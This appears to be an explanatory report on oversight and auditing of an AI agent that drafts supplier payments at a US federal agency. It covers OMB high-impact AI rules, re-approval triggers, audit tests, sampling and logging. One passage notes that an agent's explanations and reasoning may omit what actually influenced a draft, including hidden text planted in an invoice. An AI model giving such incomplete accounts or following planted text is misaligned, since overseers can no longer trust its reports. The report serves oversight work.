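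Carroll wants to keep assessment before use. The Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, had proposed skipping the requirements before authorisation and making suppliers pay if something went wrong. Carroll objects that a financial penalty can't undo the harm after an unassessed system has compromised sensitive data, although the idea may have merit for lower-risk commercial software. The same objection applies to the payments database, because a supplier could compensate the agency for a false payment, but nobody could make leaked bank details secret again.

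Both sides want a check before use and frequent testing afterwards. They differ mainly on how widely to deploy a system while doubts remain. Carroll would let one military approval cover every service by default, with exceptions for systems such as nuclear command. This is hard to reconcile with Carroll's own observation that the same technology can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. The cautious approach is better for an agent that prepares payments, because clerks can do the work in the meantime and a mistake can be expensive. The case for deploying quickly is much stronger when people are in danger until a fix arrives.

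### US rules on testing before use

Federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before deploying it, whatever their authorisation regime. The Office of Management and Budget set this requirement in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services, even if a human reviews that output. National security systems are exempt.

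Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test it under conditions that reflect its expected use;
- complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and possible harms;
- have someone in the agency who didn't help develop it review the assessment;
- get a signature from the person who accepts the risk.

An agency that rents a model it can't inspect may test it by sending it examples and examining the answers. Vought keeps the signature separate from the authorisation to operate, so a high-impact agent needs both. The same person could give both, but would have to judge separately whether the system is secure enough and whether this use of AI is acceptable.

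The invoice agent is probably not high-impact. Supplier payments aren't on the memo's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and drafting a routine payment doesn't obviously meet the general definition. Using an agent to accuse people of defrauding a benefits programme would be on the list. Even if the testing requirements don't apply to the invoice agent, it is within the memo's scope. The agency's old invoice bot was not, because the memo doesn't count bots as AI.

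A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from the requirements for high-impact AI if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency must still meet them where it can. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. In both cases, the system still needs an authorisation to operate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier phase. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed nobody had completed the independent review. Several departments, including Homeland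 Security and Justice, hadn't published an updated inventory.

The Department of Energy instead reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. One was Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Either rating would be hard to defend, because the tool's impact depends on what staff build with it. The Environmental Protection Agency also reclassified a records system. These decisions may have been correct, but FedScoop gives no reasons for them.

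Agencies were still arguing about the category's limits in August. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category. Vought's list includes pre-employment screening, but only when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so whether such AI is covered depends largely on what "supports" means. A rule for new approvals will be harder to avoid if it depends on facts that anyone can check, such as whether the agent can write to a database.

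### Which changes should require a new approval?

Under Vought's rules, agencies must plan to reassess high-impact AI after a "significant modification", which is a change to the AI, or to how an agency uses it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. That is a good test for any agent, but people can disagree about how to apply it. In Carroll's imaginary drone project, nobody has defined "significant" precisely for software updates. The manager can install an update and ask for forgiveness later, or wait months for a review while operators go without the fix.

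The agency can avoid this choice by sorting likely changes into three groups before the agent goes live. "Notify" means the agent's owner tells the authorising official before making the change, but doesn't have to wait for an answer. "Retest" means the change stays switched off until the agent passes its tests and someone other than the owner checks the results. "Reapprove" means the official makes a new decision, and the agent keeps its old configuration until then.

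| Change | Notify | Retest | Reapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agency removes a tool | An approved tool gets a new version | The agent gets a tool that it hasn't had before |
| New data | A second mailbox receives the same kind of invoice | Invoices arrive in a new language or format | The agent handles a new kind of data, such as staff expense claims |
| Write access | The agency reduces it | The daily limit rises, but supervisors still have the approved time for each draft | The agent can change records that it could previously only read |
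| New model | The agency returns to a version that it has already approved | The same provider supplies a new version | The agency changes provider |
| Less human review | A supervisor with the same training and workload takes over | The approval screen changes | Supervisors check fewer drafts or have less time for each |

Telling the official doesn't replace the consent of the system owners concerned.

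Published sources support parts of this table, but none contains the whole of it:

- **New tool.** NIST's 2025 draft guide to security plans lists a new connection to another system as a reason to review the plan early. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an approved list of tools and versions, and evaluations that cover changes of tool. Requiring a new approval for every new tool is a judgement.
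- **New data.** Vought requires monitoring of high-impact AI to detect changes in the associated data. The distinction between a new format and a new kind of data is a judgement.
- **Write access.** NIST's framework allows for a new authorisation when a change significantly alters the risk. Treating all new write access in this way is a judgement, though an easy one to defend for a payments database.
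- **New model.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents under changes of model. Reapproval for a new provider is a judgement, based on the fact that the agency's data would go to a different company.
- **Less human review.** The six agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when human approval is necessary, and that people should approve high-impact actions in advance. They don't say who must agree to reduce that review. Giving the decision to the authorising official is a judgement.

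The "notify" column is also mostly a judgement. ATARC recommends that agencies use a contract clause requiring suppliers to tell the authorising official before making any change that affects security, but this is not a rule.

Some organisations will want a stricter rule for models. An IT director at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, told the conference Will reported on that the agency uses only specific models so that it can trust what they produce. An agency with that policy might require reapproval even for a new version from the same provider.

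A reduction in human review is the easiest change to miss, because it can happen without anyone altering a setting. Suppose the official approved the agent on the basis that two supervisors would share the work of reviewing its drafts. If one leaves, the other has half as long for each draft, but the nightly comparison of the plan with the live system would show no discrepancy. The agency could detect the change by checking when supervisors open and approve drafts. It could then halve the daily limit until it hires a replacement or the official accepts the shorter review.

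Urgent fixes need their own rule so that the agency doesn't have to leave a known flaw in a running agent. The agency can immediately make a change that only reduces what the agent can do, such as blocking attachments from unknown senders, as long as it notifies the official and tests the next day that the agent still works. If a fix would give the agent more access, the agency can stop the agent and have clerks take over until the official decides.

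Small changes can add up. Over a year, the agent might get three new model versions, two invoice formats and a redesigned approval screen, and pass its tests each time. The official would be responsible for an agent quite unlike the one in the original package. A sensible precaution is for the official to review the whole agent after every five retested changes, or after a year if sooner. The number five is arbitrary, but a fixed number is better than waiting for someone to decide that enough has changed.

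The agent's owner shouldn't decide which column a change belongs in, because the owner benefits from the quickest one. The database's security staff could decide instead, with the authorising official settling disagreements. They should record a reason whenever they choose a lighter response than the table gives, so an auditor can see how often the agency made exceptions.

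## What can an auditor test, and how could the audit come sooner?

An auditor can test both the design and the operation of the invoice agent's controls. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the problem when everyone follows it, and it operated well if it did so throughout a period.

For example, supervisors are supposed to reject any draft that doesn't match its invoice. The design is sound if the approval screen shows both documents and supervisors have time to compare them. An auditor can check the screen and the staffing before launch. The control operated well from January to June if supervisors were still comparing the documents carefully in June, and an auditor can test that only after those six months.

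The difference is smaller for automatic controls. If the database blocks the agent from approving a payment the day before launch, it should do the same a month later, unless somebody has changed the control. The auditor still needs a record of changes to establish that the block was on all month.

Federal auditors rate security programmes on a five-level scale that separates design from operation. Under CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), a programme is at level 2, "defined", if it has written policies but staff don't follow them consistently. It reaches level 3 when staff follow them consistently, and level 4, which the Office of Management and Budget considers effective, when the agency also measures how well the policies work. GSA's bot monitoring would have been at level 2 at best, because the duties existed only on paper. A new agent's controls can hardly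 get past level 2 before launch.

### Five tests for the invoice agent

| Test | What the auditor does | Possible before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Compares the agent register with the live accounts in each system | Yes |
| Connections | Compares the security plan with the agent's settings and network traffic | Settings only |
| Authority | Traces a sample of drafts back to the person who authorised the work | Only in a test copy |
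| Blocked actions | Tries to do what the plan forbids | Yes |
| Removal | Compares retirement dates with the dates when access ended | Only as a drill |

For the accounts test, the auditor should get the list of accounts directly from each system, because a list from the agent's owner would leave out any account the owner has forgotten.

The auditor also has to check what each account can do. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an April audit of access to the Treasury's payment systems, shows how, although it covered people, not agents. A January 2025 executive order created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and told agencies to set up DOGE teams. GAO compared one team member's approved access requests with that employee's live accounts and privileges. The employee was supposed to have read-only access, but for about a day the account could also change and delete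 payment data in one system, which the employee didn't use during that time.

The requester had amended the request several times, and the last entry asked for "read/write" access. An auditor who compared the account with only that entry might have seen a match. The invoice agent's auditor should therefore start by working out what access the task needs, and also check the latest signed form.

To test connections, the auditor could compare the plan with a month of records from the network gateway. Any recorded destination missing from the plan is a finding. The auditor could also ask about permitted connections that the agent never used, because the agency can probably remove them.

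In the authority test, the auditor should be able to trace each draft to an invoice, a token, a particular copy of the agent and the standing instruction from the head of accounts payable. The auditor should also work in the other direction, picking payments from the nightly file and looking for the drafts behind them, because a sample drawn only from the agent's log can't include an action the log missed.

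This tracing fails when one person acts through another's account. A second DOGE employee at the Treasury had no account for the payment systems, but could ask staff to open any of them and show particular data. Officials told GAO they couldn't list all the systems this employee saw, because "over the shoulder" access leaves no logs directly linked to the viewer. An agent that uses a clerk's login creates much the same problem.

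To test whether the agent is blocked from approving a payment, the auditor should send the request directly to a test copy of the database, using test credentials with the agent's permissions. The database should reject the request, the log should record the rejection, and the security staff should get an alert if the plan specifies one. Asking the agent to approve the payment is a poor test, because a refusal may show only that the model declined this time.

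A removal test should cover the whole retirement procedure. The Treasury's payments bureau ended the first employee's access on the day the employee resigned, but nobody held the required exit interview or obtained a signed acknowledgement of the duty to protect data after leaving. A test of the access date alone would have missed both omissions. For an agent, the steps people are most likely to forget may be deleting its memory and the model provider's copies of its data. If the agency hasn't retired any agents yet, the auditor can ask it to retire a test agent.

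### What does a clean sample prove?

Suppose a share p of the agent's drafts breach policy, and the auditor examines n drafts chosen at random from a large number. The chance of finding no breach is

chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of drafts breach policy and the auditor examines 60, the chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A clean sample of 60 is therefore good evidence that the breach rate is below 5%. It is much weaker evidence against lower rates:

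| Drafts that breach policy | Chance that 60 random drafts show none | Drafts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. If the auditor notices only four out of five, the chance of finding no breaches when the breach rate is 5% rises to about 8.6%.

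Rare failures can do serious damage without showing up in a sample. The agent prepares 52,000 drafts a year (200 a day for 260 working days). If a thief gets ten false invoices through, a random sample of 60 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. Even a sample of 600 would probably miss them all.

Clustered failures are easy to miss when an auditor saves time by sampling only a few days. Suppose a bad model update makes every draft wrong for 13 days of the year, which is 5% of the total. If the auditor draws 60 drafts at random from the whole year, the chance of missing the problem is still about 4.6%. If the auditor instead picks three days at random and reads 20 drafts from each, the chance of missing it is about 86%.

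It makes sense to add drafts where trouble is most likely, such as those from the first days after each model update, the first payment to each new supplier and the largest payments. The auditor should report these results separately, because they are a poor guide to the overall breach rate. Software can also compare all 52,000 drafts with their purchase orders, which would free people to examine questions of judgement, such as whether the agent should have left an unclear invoice for a clerk.

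### What the log must hold

The logs already planned for the invoice agent cover the versions in use, every tool call and the person whose authority the agent used. For the five tests, they also need to contain:

- the input exactly as the model received it, including any hidden text;
- every request that another system refused, with the time;
- the supervisor who approved or rejected each draft;
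- every change to the agent's permissions and settings.

Each log entry should have a serial number, so that a gap shows where somebody has deleted one. The agency should also store a copy of the log that the agent's owner can't alter. The log will contain suppliers' bank details, so it needs protection as strong as the database's.

The agency also has to keep the log long enough for auditors to use it. GSA's auditors started 57 months after the bot programme did. If an agency kept its logs for only two years, auditors who arrived that late would have no logs from the first 33 months.

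An agent's own explanation of its actions is weak evidence. If an auditor asks why the agent drafted a $42,000 payment, the model will write a plausible answer, but that answer is new text, not a record of what caused the draft. The answer might include the price increase but omit that the new price came from hidden text. Reasoning the model wrote while preparing the draft is somewhat better evidence, but it can also leave out what influenced the draft.

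Auditors already treat people's explanations with similar caution. Treasury officials said they had briefed the DOGE employee on protecting information, and believed this met the training requirement. They could show GAO that a meeting took place but had no document listing its topics, and GAO rated the training control as partially implemented. An auditor can still use an agent's explanation to decide what to check. If the explanation mentions a price rise, the auditor can look for one in the purchase order.

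### What happens when an agency withholds the records?

GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, examined DOGE teams' access at six agencies and shows how little auditors can conclude without records. Like the Treasury audit, it was about people, but auditors would need much the same evidence about agents.

Four of the agencies reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems for managing contracts, grants, staff and finances. GAO couldn't determine whether team members could view personal information or modify data. The other two, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, didn't answer GAO's questions about which systems their teams could use.

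Evidence about controls was also incomplete. Three agencies supplied none. The Department of Education supplied signed rules of behaviour for five of its six team members, but didn't respond to repeated requests for the sixth.

*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agencies gave different reasons. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration doubted that GAO had the authority to conduct an audit for a ranking member, the senior minority-party member of a congressional committee. Three other agencies cited pending litigation or the nature of the information. GAO replied that it had a legal right to the records and had routinely obtained such information from these and other agencies. Litigation may justify not publishing a record, but it is a weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor who must protect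 it as carefully as the agency does.

GAO began its audit in March 2025, only about two months after the executive order, but took 18 months to publish its report. By then, DOGE's temporary organisation had been closed for almost three months. Improper access could have begun and ended in the meantime, and the report cannot show whether it did.

Auditors can use complete records to clear people as well as to expose mistakes. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO traced seven requests for access by DOGE staff. The board had created accounts for two of the requests, but the staff never activated them, and the board later disabled them. GAO could therefore report finding no evidence that the staff had entered the systems between April and July 2025.

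A late audit can also lose witnesses. GAO tried to contact the employee who had viewed the Treasury's systems over other people's shoulders, but had received no reply by the time it published, more than ten months after the employee left. Similarly, once the provider withdraws an agent's model version, the auditor can no longer rerun it on the same invoice.

Starting early is therefore not enough if the auditor has to ask for each record. The authorising official could make approval conditional on the auditor having a read-only account for the log from the first day. Managers who later wanted to withhold the log would have to cut off that access, which is more noticeable than ignoring a letter asking for it.

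### Would the yearly evaluation find an agent?

Whether evaluators find an agent during the yearly FISMA evaluation depends partly on the questions they have to answer. There were 25 sets of questions for fiscal year 2026. The Office of Management and Budget had planned to reconsider them for that year, but on 17 March 2026 it and the inspectors general's council told auditors to reuse the 2025 version, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026).

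The questions on governance, suppliers, inventories, configuration and access don't mention AI or agents, but some could still lead an evaluator to an agent. One is whether the agency has a complete inventory of its systems and the connections between them. Another is whether it limits and reviews privileged accounts and logs their activity. But the invoice agent can do less than an ordinary clerk, so it could prepare 200 payments a day without counting as privileged.

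The evaluation isn't quick either. The Gulf Coast council is a small body whose office network consists of laptops with no servers. Its evaluation covered April 2025 to March 2026, and the Treasury Office of Inspector General issued it on 10 August 2026. An agent that went live on the first day of that period would have waited more than 16 months for the report. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), which covers fiscal year 2025, came out on 14 July 2026, more than nine months after that year ended. Including agents in the evaluation questions would help evaluators notice them, but wouldn't shorten the wait much.

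The Institute of Internal Auditors' global standards similarly require a company's auditors to base their audit plan on a risk assessment that they repeat at least once a year. They can add an agent to the plan between assessments, provided somebody tells them about it.

### Four ways to shorten the wait

An organisation can bring the first independent check forward in at least four ways. The times and costs in the table are rough judgements.

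| Approach | First finding | Main gap | Cost | Threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness review | Before launch | Whether people keep following the controls | Days of an auditor's time | Auditors later judge a design they helped to shape |
| First audit at a fixed date or level of use | A few months after launch | Problems that begin later | Weeks for each agent | Managers influence the timing or scope |
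| Continuous auditing | Within a day or so | Anything the tests don't look for | High at first, then low for each similar agent | Managers start to rely on the auditors' alerts |
| Embedded outside assessor | Within days | Whatever the organisation keeps from the assessor | Highest, because the assessor stays | The assessor depends on the organisation for access and often for pay |

In a readiness review before launch, an auditor can compare accounts with the register, try the blocked actions and confirm that the log works. The review is cheap, and the agency can fix any problems before the agent handles a real payment. Publishing the review would reduce the audit lag to zero, even though nobody would yet know how the controls work in daily use. The agency should therefore report the lag separately for the controls' design and their operation.

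The auditor should identify weaknesses but leave design and approval to managers. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, auditors who were responsible for an activity in the previous 12 months are presumed not to be objective about it. Giving the later audit to a different person is a sensible precaution even if the first auditor only gave advice.

The agency could schedule the first audit for 90 days after the agent's first live access or after 5,000 drafts, whichever comes first. If the invoice agent produced 20 drafts a day for 15 working days and then 200 a day, it would reach 5,000 after about 39 working days, or eight weeks. A busy agent would therefore be audited early, and a slow one would still be audited at 90 days. The database should keep the count, so that the agent's owner can't delay the audit by underreporting its use.

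If the fieldwork took six weeks and the report another four, the lag would be about 18 weeks. That is ambitious, since fieldwork and reporting took at least a year in the bot audits, but those audits covered whole programmes and this one would consist of five tests on one agent. An inspector general chooses which audits to do, so an agency can't promise one by a certain date. The agency could hire an outside firm for the first audit and give the inspector general the results.

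In **continuous auditing**, the auditors run their own tests on the agent's records every day. The tests may look like the agency's monitoring, but the auditors write them, control them and receive the results. If managers stop monitoring because the auditors' alerts are good enough, the auditors become part of the control and can no longer judge it independently. They should therefore test whether managers found each problem on their own. They also need to publish their findings regularly, because a private alert doesn't end the audit lag.

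The word "continuous" can mean much less than this. According to CISA, the Office of Management and Budget encouraged agencies to move towards "a continuous assessment process" for their yearly evaluations. In practice, inspectors general began examining a core set of questions every year and spread the rest over two years.

**Embedded assessors.** An outside assessor who works inside the organisation can see a problem as it develops and question the people involved before they leave. Bank regulators have long done something similar by assigning full-time examiners to large banks. Those examiners have a regulator's legal powers, though, while an assessor under contract has only the rights in the contract. The contract should let the assessor choose what to examine and publish findings that the organisation dislikes, with narrow exceptions for secrets, and should make it hard for managers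 to dismiss the assessor early. Assessors who stay a long time can become too sympathetic, so organisations should rotate them.

A full-time assessor would be excessive for one invoice agent. The expense is easier to justify for a company that develops agents or an agency that runs hundreds of them on one platform. For the invoice agent, the agency would do better to pay for a readiness review and a fixed first audit, then add continuous tests once it has enough similar agents to spread the cost across.
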